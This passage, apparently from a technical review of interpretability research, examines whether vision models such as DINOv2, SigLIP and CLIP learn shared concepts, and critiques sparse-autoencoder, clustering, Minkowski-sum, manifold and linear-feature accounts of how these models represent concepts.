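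A better baseline would apply the same filters to masks shuffled between videos, or to untrained copies of the models. Shuffling would be especially useful for concepts that mark a fixed position, because if all four models have a concept for the centre of the frame, the masks overlap whatever the videos show.

A score of 17 per cent can still reflect substantial overlap. If each mask covers 20 patches, with 9 common to all four models and the other 11 unique to each, the combined area is 9 + 4 × 11 = 53 patches. The score is then 9/53, or 17 per cent, even though almost half of every mask is common to all four models. Some of the groups also look meaningful, including one that follows an object in the late layers of all four models.

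### One dictionary for several models

Matching concepts after training a separate SAE on each model is slow, and the result depends on the individual runs. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained a single SAE on three image models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a transformer trained on ImageNet labels (called ViT below). Each model has its own encoder and dictionary, but all three share a list of 6,144 concepts. At each training step, the SAE encodes a batch of activations from one randomly chosen model and learns to reconstruct all three models' activations from that code.

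To see which concepts are shared, they counted how often each concept fires in each of the three models and computed the normalized entropy of how its firings are divided among them. The entropy is 1 if a concept fires equally often in all three models, 0.63 if it fires equally often in only two, and 0 if it fires in only one. More than 1,000 concepts scored close to 1, another group scored around 0.6, and very few fired in only one model.

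A concept can fire equally often in each model but on different patches. On average, the share of a concept's activations that occurred in all three models at once was 27 per cent for DINOv2, 33 per cent for ViT and 34 per cent for SigLIP. The share was 50 to 80 per cent for roughly the 100 concepts that contribute most to reconstruction.

The training objective favours shared concepts, because a concept that exists only in DINOv2 can't help the SAE reconstruct SigLIP's activations. The high entropies therefore show that a shared list of concepts is possible, but not that the same list would emerge from each model separately. Better evidence is that one model's code could explain some of the variance in another model's activations.

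Thasarathan and colleagues also compared the shared dictionary with SAEs trained on one model at a time. They matched concepts one to one and counted those with a cosine similarity above 0.5. The matches made up 38 per cent of concepts for ViT, 26 per cent for DINOv2 and 23 per cent for SigLIP, against none for random vectors. The researchers suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. It may, but ordinary SAEs also learn partly different concepts when retrained on the same model. Training a second separate SAE on each model would have shown how much mismatch to expect from retraining alone.

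They report that the most widely shared concepts are also the most important, with a correlation of 0.63, rising to 0.89 among concepts that fire together more than 1,000 times. Part of this correlation comes from how they defined the two measures. They measured sharing by the number of joint activations rather than the proportion, and their importance score depends on a concept's average activation, so a concept that fires often tends to score high on both.

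Some concepts fired only in DINOv2, including those for lines that converge towards a vanishing point, tilted views and the top faces of boxes. Thasarathan and colleagues link these to DINOv2's training on different views of the same picture.

### Where in the network models agree

In *Beyond Scalars*, Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024) compared four transformers with the same architecture: CLIP, DINO, MAE and one trained on ImageNet labels. They clustered patches separately in each layer of each model, allowing curved clusters, and compared the clusterings with a version of the Rand index. For every pair of patches, this index checks whether two clusterings agree on keeping the pair together or apart.

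For example, one model might group two ears with a patch of fur and leave grass on its own, while another groups the ears together and the fur with the grass. The groupings match on three of the six pairs (ear with ear, and each ear with grass), so the index is 0.5. Vielhaben and colleagues use degrees of membership instead of all-or-nothing clusters, but the principle is the same.

Every pair of models had more similar concepts in the first half of the network than in the second. The researchers conclude that models learn similar basic features and then specialise for their training tasks. In layer 6, DINO and MAE shared concepts for blurriness and zebra stripes, but differed on one for fountains and fog.

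Some of the disagreement in late layers probably comes from the clustering itself. When Vielhaben and colleagues repeated the clustering on the same model, agreement between runs also fell with depth, to about 0.84 in the late layers of most models. The absolute values are also hard to interpret. Two unrelated clusterings that each assign every patch to exactly one of 100 equal-sized clusters would score 0.98, because both put almost every pair of patches in different clusters. The figure changes when patches can belong partly to several clusters, but the index still needs a chance baseline, and its most useful results are comparisons between similar layers.

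### A comparison of 162 models

The broadest study so far is *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, by Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026). It covers 162 models, including 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers. For each model, the researchers recorded the second-to-last layer's responses to 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. They then computed the similarity between its responses to each pair of photographs and factorised the resulting similarity matrix into 50 non-negative dimensions.

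Each dimension is a list of weights, one per photograph, so dimensions from different models can be compared directly. The universality score pairs the dimensions of two models one-to-one, takes the squared cosine similarity of each pair, and averages this over all the other models. A correction based on shuffled photographs puts chance agreement near 0.

The most universal dimension scored 0.54, only 64 per cent of the 0.84 agreement typical between two runs of the factorisation on one model. Many others scored close to zero. The models share some structure, but a large part is specific to each.

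People found the more universal dimensions much easier to understand. Crowd workers looked at the top 64 photographs for each of 1,059 dimensions and judged whether the photographs shared a meaning or a visual appearance. They found neither for 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with only 4 per cent of the most universal. For 80 per cent of the most universal dimensions, they found a shared meaning, sometimes along with a shared appearance.

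However, universal dimensions were not more important to the models. The correlation between a dimension's universality and the variance lost by removing it was only 0.01. Thasarathan and colleagues found a strong correlation, and the difference is consistent with the suspicion that frequency inflated theirs. Keeping only the concepts that recur across models would give a more readable description, but would leave out structure that matters just as much to each model.

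### Why models agree

The same concepts may recur across models because the world has a structure that any good visual system picks up. For example, dogs differ from chairs in many ways, so separating them is useful for almost any task. The concepts may instead recur because the models learned from similar photographs, or because researchers applied the same method and test images to all of them.

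The method alone can't explain the results of Mahner and colleagues, because untrained networks scored near the bottom of their scale. The Rosetta concepts have no such control, so their masks may overlap partly because the same algorithm divided up the same videos.

Shared training data is harder to rule out as an explanation. In the study by Vielhaben and colleagues, DINO, MAE and the model trained on labels all learned from ImageNet, yet DINO and MAE agreed more with each other than with the label-trained model. So the same images don't guarantee the same concepts, and the training task matters too. Mahner and colleagues found that training on a larger version of ImageNet didn't make a model's dimensions more universal, and that seven CLIP models trained on different web collections had unusually similar scores. But all these collections consist largely of photographs that people chose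 to take and put online, so they all reflect what people consider worth photographing.

More extreme differences in training did affect universality. A network trained only on faces had an average universality of 0.056, compared with 0.102 to 0.106 for networks of the same kind trained on varied objects. Among networks with the same architecture and images but different tasks, those that learned to recognise objects and scenes had the most universal dimensions. Mahner and colleagues argue that no single design choice accounts for universality, but some of their comparisons were too small to show much. One comparison of nine models estimated a large effect of the training objective that was not statistically significant.

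The best evidence that universal dimensions reflect structure in the world comes from animals, which didn't learn from internet photographs. The more universal a model's dimensions were, the better it predicted neural activity in a visual area of two macaques' brains (a correlation of 0.74) and which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (0.76). Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted 42 per cent of people's choices and the other half predicted 37 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

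Conversely, eight of nine models became more universal after further training to match people's similarity judgements. This could be because people and models discover a common structure, or because researchers mostly build models for tasks people care about and test them on objects people have names for.

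## Whether concepts form separate clusters at all

Matching concepts across runs and models assumes that separate concepts exist. K-means always returns separate groups and an SAE always returns a list of separate atoms, so neither result shows whether a model's activations divide that way. For *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel and colleagues built a large dictionary of concepts for DINOv2 and studied how those concepts relate to each other.

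One relaxed archetypal SAE has 32,000 atoms and was trained on 1.4 million ImageNet images, using 128,000 k-means centroids. With about eight concepts active per token, it explains more than 88 per cent of the variance in the activations.

### Which concepts different tasks use

To find which concepts matter for a task, they took a linear classifier trained on DINOv2's activations and scored each concept by its average contribution to the output, the same *z*(*d*·*w*) as in the St Bernard example.

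Classifying ImageNet photographs used a wide range of concepts. Segmentation, which labels each part of an image, used fewer, and the 50 most important all fired along outlines, such as those of limbs, domes and roofs. Fel and colleagues' conclusion that segmentation relies exclusively on boundary detectors is too strong, because a segmentation model also has to name what lies inside the outline, and 50 concepts are a tiny part of the dictionary.

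To study depth estimation, researchers altered photographs in five ways, including blurring and warping, and recorded which concepts changed. They found three families of depth cues: converging lines, shadows, and transitions between finely detailed and less detailed areas. Many concepts responded to several kinds of alteration, so the families overlap.

The "Elsewhere" concepts from the first section fire around an animal but not on it, and stop firing if the animal is removed. The classifier uses the average of the patch tokens as well as the CLS token, so class information stored in the token for a patch of grass can still affect the predicted class.

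A heat map of such a concept highlights the grass around a rabbit, and most people would name the concept "grass". To find out what the concept depends on, Fel and colleagues masked random parts of an image 8,000 times and measured how active the concept was when each area remained visible. The animal mattered most. A heat map shows where a concept is active, but the cause may be elsewhere in the image, so checking a name also requires masking.

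Fel and colleagues interpret these concepts as a form of logic, "not the object, but the object exists". They also mention a simpler possibility, that evidence about the object spreads into the background. In that case, the SAE might create the hole in the heat map. Suppose every token carries a faint "rabbit in this picture" signal. On the rabbit, more specific atoms such as "rabbit's ear" may already include that signal, so the general concept switches off there, as in feature absorption. Checking whether the tokens' dot product with the "Elsewhere" atom also drops on the rabbit would help distinguish the two explanations.

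### Little sign of separate groups

The 100 most important concepts for each task have more similar atoms than concepts in general, and they occupy fewer dimensions than a random set. Some of this apparent grouping results from selecting concepts by importance. For a classifier with one output, the atoms of the selected concepts all tend to point partly along the classifier's weights. Two atoms that each have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with those weights, and are otherwise random, have an expected similarity of 0.25 with each other. Concepts selected using random classifier weights would therefore be a better control than randomly chosen concepts.

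The atoms also overlap more than random directions would, which Fel and colleagues consider a departure from the linear representation hypothesis. However, archetypal SAEs produce atoms that are more similar to one another than those of TopK SAEs on the same model, so part of the overlap probably comes from the method. Some atoms form nearly opposite pairs, such as "white shirt" and "black shirt" or "person on the left" and "person on the right". Because SAE codes can't be negative, an SAE needs two atoms to cover both ends of one axis. Such a pair may therefore represent one property rather than two.

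A more direct test is whether concepts fire together in groups. For every pair of concepts, Fel and colleagues multiplied the two codes and added up the products over all tokens. This gives the co-activation matrix *G* = *Z*ᵀ*Z*. Its eigenvalues measure how much of the joint activity follows each of several independent patterns. Here are two made-up cases with four concepts, where each concept has a co-activation of 1 with itself:

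| Which concepts fire together | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| Two separate pairs (0.9 within each pair, 0 between them) | 1.9, 1.9, 0.1, 0.1 |
| A chain (0.5 between neighbours, 0 otherwise) | 1.81, 1.31, 0.69, 0.19 |

Separate pairs produce a gap after the second eigenvalue, while the chain has no clear division into clusters. DINOv2's eigenvalues resembled the chain's, declining smoothly with no gap. The spectrum also differed from that of a shuffled matrix, so concepts don't fire together at random. Concepts that often fired together were only slightly more likely to have similar atoms (a correlation of 0.28), and the way an SAE reconstructs activations may guarantee some positive correlation.

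A smooth decline in the eigenvalues is consistent with a lack of separate groups but doesn't rule them out, because thousands of groups that differ in size and in how often they fire would also produce eigenvalues of every size. The matrix also can't reveal groups of mutually exclusive concepts. Codes are never negative, so two concepts that never share a token get a zero whether they are alternatives, like two head positions, or unrelated.

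### Why clusters on a map are weak evidence

Researchers often display a dictionary as a two-dimensional map made with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep each point's nearest neighbours in the original space close together on the map. It can't preserve all the distances among points in 768 dimensions, so the gaps between clusters and the density within them may be misleading. It can also split a continuous arrangement into separate clusters. Fel and colleagues' maps show groupings by task, but the researchers warn users of their interactive map to treat its large-scale clusters with caution.

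The same problem affects methods that run a clustering algorithm on UMAP's output. Vielhaben and colleagues, who compared concepts across four vision transformers, did this because density-based clustering doesn't work well in 768 dimensions. Their algorithm, HDBSCAN, groups points in dense regions, and they acknowledge that UMAP doesn't fully preserve density. They also tuned the settings to increase a score that rewards dense, well-separated clusters. But unlike k-means, HDBSCAN can leave points unassigned as noise, and they report how often it did.

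Real clusters on a map can also depend on how a network was trained. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists of which words from a 10,000-word vocabulary occur in a passage. When the networks compressed the lists to 200 dimensions, verbs, names and sports terms formed distinct clusters in a UMAP plot. With 800 dimensions the clusters faded, but they returned when training penalised large weights. The text was the same each time, so the clusters reflected how the network compressed the words as well as what the words meant.

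### Groups based on position or storage

Some groups are real but have little to do with image content. Three concepts in the DINOv2 dictionary fire weakly on a huge number of tokens and encode position. Others fire only near the left or bottom of the frame. Only one concept fires exclusively on the CLS token. It fires in every image and probably represents that token's position embedding.

Fel and colleagues looked for such concepts by averaging each concept's activation at every token position over 1.4 million images, then computing the entropy of the result. Low entropy means that a concept favours a few positions. On a grid of 256 patches, a concept that fires equally everywhere has an entropy of 8 bits, and one that fires in only a single patch has 0. A concept restricted to the left half still has 7 bits, so a strict cut-off would miss it. A preference for one area may also come from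 the photographs, since skies are usually at the top. Moving the same content to another part of the frame would show whether the concept depends on position or on content.

The high-norm patch tokens described in the section on sparse autoencoders are another source of misleading clusters. Darcet and colleagues found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) that classifiers could recognise the whole image better from these tokens than from ordinary patch tokens. But the high-norm tokens had lost much of the information about their own patch, including its position and pixels. Darcet and colleagues therefore added registers, which are extra tokens that store the image-level information instead and are discarded at the output.

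K-means is particularly sensitive to high-norm tokens. If one token's vector is ten times as long as the others, its squared distance from an ordinary centroid is roughly a hundred times as large as usual, so k-means may put a few such tokens in their own cluster. The image patches in that cluster would show plain walls and sky. Rescaling every token to length one keeps length from dominating the distances, but it doesn't restore the local information those tokens have lost.

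Adding registers may not require retraining the model. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the high norms to a small set of neurons and adds registers to an already trained model, which then performs comparably to models trained with registers. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) investigates another possible cause of the high norms, feedback from the CLS token into the patches. It also isn't obvious which tokens to count as outliers. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) uses the top 2 per cent of each model's tokens. This rule flags some tokens in every model, so further tests have to show that the flagged tokens behave differently from the rest.

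Registers and high-norm patches seem to store slightly different information. According to *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026), register features group more by meaning, and high-norm patch features more by structure and texture. Registers don't remove all information about objects from the background, since the DINOv2 model with the "Elsewhere" concepts has four registers.

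### The Minkowski Representation Hypothesis

Position doesn't explain all of the structure within an image. When Fel and colleagues removed the positional directions from the tokens of a rabbit photograph, the remaining activations still varied smoothly, following the outlines of the rabbit. The tokens seemed to lie between a few extremes instead of in separate clusters. Fel and colleagues propose the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, an explanation based on attention.

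An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, so its output lies in the convex hull of those vectors. The layer adds the outputs of its heads, so the total lies in the Minkowski sum of the heads' convex hulls, which is the set of all sums that take one point from each hull.

Suppose a layer has two heads, and each can attend to two tokens. After the output map, their value vectors are:

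| Head | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | Rabbit (1, 0) | Fox (3, 0) |
| Colour | Brown (0, 1) | White (0, 2) |

If the animal head gives 75 per cent of its attention to the rabbit and the colour head divides its attention equally between brown and white, the outputs are (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5), and their sum is (1.5, 1.5). The possible sums fill a rectangle whose corners are "brown rabbit" (1, 1), "white rabbit" (1, 2), "brown fox" (3, 1) and "white fox" (3, 2).

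Whether this rectangle contains clusters depends on how sharp the attention is. If the winning score is usually 5 points higher, the softmax gives the other value only 0.7 per cent of the weight. The tokens then gather at the corners, and k-means can find four clusters. If the scores differ by only 0.5, the other value gets 38 per cent, so many tokens lie in the middle and any division into clusters is arbitrary. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) found a clustered version of this structure in a transformer trained on multiplication. The head outputs formed a cluster for each value of one digit, and each cluster contained smaller clusters, in the same arrangement, for the values of the other digit.

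Fel and colleagues prove that the output of an attention step always lies in a Minkowski sum of this kind, and that the heads can reach practically every point in it if each head can produce any pattern of attention. A head of width 64 can't produce every pattern over DINOv2's 261 tokens. It may still reach most of its region, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

The hypothesis also makes three claims that don't follow from the proof. It holds that all of a layer's activations form a Minkowski sum built from a fixed set of landmarks, called archetypes; that each token uses only a few of the regions; and that archetypes from the same region form blocks in the co-activation matrix. In the proof, the regions change with every image because the value vectors do. Every head also contributes to every token, and the residual stream contains the outputs of feed-forward steps, which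 the proof doesn't cover.

The evidence for these further claims is mixed. Fel and colleagues found that straight lines between two tokens quickly left the area where real tokens lie, while paths through neighbouring tokens stayed close to it. The finding about paths is almost inevitable, since they run through real tokens. The finding about straight lines is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, because a Minkowski sum of convex regions is convex and so contains the straight line between any two of its points. For example, the line from "brown rabbit" to "white fox" stays inside the rectangle. The finding fits the hypothesis only if real tokens occupy separate parts of the sum, perhaps because each token uses just a few regions.

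They also reconstructed each image's tokens as weighted averages of about ten archetypes and matched or beat the SAE's accuracy. But they fitted a separate set of archetypes to each image, whereas the SAE uses one dictionary for all images. Ten archetypes span at most nine dimensions, so PCA with nine components would reconstruct the same tokens at least as well. The result shows that the tokens of one image vary in few dimensions but doesn't establish that they are mixtures of landmarks.

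The archetypes' co-activation matrix showed blocks, unlike the SAE's. But Fel and colleagues had first sorted it by clustering, which makes blocks easier to see in any matrix. Comparing it with a shuffled matrix sorted the same way would show how much of the pattern is real. Fel and colleagues call all this evidence preliminary and the hypothesis a working one.

The hypothesis predicts that steering a token from "rabbit" towards "fox" will change the model's output until the token reaches the fox landmark. Pushing the token further should have no more effect, or even reverse the change, because no attention weights can produce a point beyond that landmark. In the steering experiments on CLIP, the effect did level off at high strengths, but CLIP's rescaling of the final token could also explain that.

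Fel and colleagues also suggest looking for blocks that correspond to individual heads. The final activations aren't enough to recover the regions, because different sets of regions can have the same sum. In the example, two heads, one covering (1, 0) to (2, 0) and the other (0, 0) to (1, 0), could replace the animal head without changing the rectangle. Researchers would need to record each head's output separately. *The Polytopal Neural Network* (2026) avoids this difficulty by building a network whose tokens are mixtures of 200 shared archetypes, but that can't show whether DINOv2 learned such a structure by itself.

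### Concepts as curves and cones

A concept may also be a curve or a surface. Hue, for example, runs from red through yellow, green and blue back to red, so a model could represent it as a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) treats each activation as a sum of points from several such shapes, or manifolds. If every shape is a straight ray from zero, this description reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

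An SAE can represent the hue circle in different ways. Four atoms at right angles can reconstruct every hue exactly, with at most two active at once. If only one atom can be active, the SAE might use 36 atoms, one for every 10 degrees, and each would look like a separate concept. Another run could divide the same circle at different places, so its atoms wouldn't match those from the first run. This could explain some of the instability between runs.

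Bhalla and colleagues found that activations for days, colours, temperatures and years form circles and curves in the language model Llama 3.1-8B. When they moved an activation from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday", the model's output changed gradually. The SAEs they trained spread each shape over many partly redundant features. Some features for years fired on years with the same final digit, and others encoded the decade.

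To regroup the features, they fitted a statistical model of which ones fire together or exclude each other, after accounting for how often each fires. This recovered the groups for colours and temperature, among others, and revealed a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Comparing the directions of the atoms did not recover the known groups. The statistical model would be worth trying on DINOv2, because it can detect mutual exclusion, which Fel and colleagues' co-activation matrix can't show.

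There is some evidence of such shapes in vision. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun replace single atoms with small groups that switch on together. They report that most concepts in the vision models they studied have more than one dimension. The accompanying paper is *Structuring Sparsity* (2026). A method that offers each concept several dimensions may use them even when one is enough, so it would be useful to compare these results with results for artificial one-dimensional concepts.

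Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, use a less restrictive shape called a concept cone. It contains every weighted sum of a dictionary's atoms in which no weight is negative. If the atoms are "fur" at (1, 0) and "grass" at (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative. A concept that people have labelled can lie inside the cone even if no single atom matches it.

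Lying inside the cone is weak evidence on its own, though. For DINOv2 on ImageNet, the cone of an untrained SAE covered 87 per cent of the labelled concept directions, because its random atoms point in every direction, while the cone of a trained SAE covered 1 per cent. The trained SAE's codes predicted the scores for the labelled concepts much better, explaining 77 per cent of their variance compared with 27 per cent for the untrained one. Rocchi and colleagues therefore recommend using several measures together.

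Each view makes a prediction that doesn't follow from treating every concept as a single direction:

| View | What a concept is | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Minkowski sum | A landmark and the region around it | Steering stops working beyond the landmark |
| Manifold | A curve or surface | Features form groups that trace a continuous property |
| Cone | A set of non-negative mixtures | A mixture of atoms can match a concept that no single atom matches |

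### The case for linear features

Defenders of linear features argue that many of these findings are compatible with their view. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) showed that language models represent days and months as circles. Chris Olah replied in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He argued that "linear" should mean that features add together and that a stronger feature is a longer vector, which allows a linear feature to have several dimensions. The hue circle, for example, defines a continuous family of rays, one through each point. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also notes that linear features need not be one-dimensional, and it treats the hypothesis as several different claims.

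Under this definition, manifolds and cones can be linear. The Minkowski hypothesis is harder to reconcile with the definition because its regions are bounded. Doubling a linear feature should only make it stronger, but doubling "fox" from (3, 0) to (6, 0) moves it outside its region.

Apparent curves can also come from one-dimensional features. In Prieto and colleagues' networks, each month was a separate yes-or-no feature, yet the twelve months formed a circle because neighbouring months tend to occur in the same texts. A circle in a plot therefore doesn't prove that the model represents the time of year as a continuous quantity. Olah suggests checking the points in between, for example whether the model places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday.

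*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) provides more direct evidence for separate features. If a model has a fixed set of basic features, larger SAEs should keep the common ones and add rarer ones. If concepts are curves, larger SAEs might instead split them into finer and finer pieces. In two language embedding models, about 70 per cent of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 units had matches in all the larger SAEs, up to 131,072 units. The other 30 per cent could be pieces of curves or features that the SAEs learned badly.

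*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that vision models must represent concepts linearly and in perpendicular directions to handle new combinations of familiar ones. If so, a model that can recognise a blue banana without having seen one would need to represent colour and object in perpendicular directions. This doesn't require every property of an image to be represented that way.

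Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, devised a way to separate straight features from curved ones. If a concept is a ray from zero, a small step along it points in the same direction as the activation, but if it is a circle centred on zero, the step is at right angles to the activation. They used this to split language model activations into a mostly linear part and a mostly curved part. The linear part contained most of the interpretable information, except in some tasks known to involve curved shapes.

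Running this test on DINOv2 would help show how many of its concepts are curves. It would not settle the Minkowski hypothesis, because inside a filled region like the rectangle, small steps are possible in every direction and the whole activation would count as linear. Steering past a suspected landmark would test the hypothesis better, especially in an early layer and with the token's length held constant. Holding the length constant would rule out rescaling as the reason the effect levels off.
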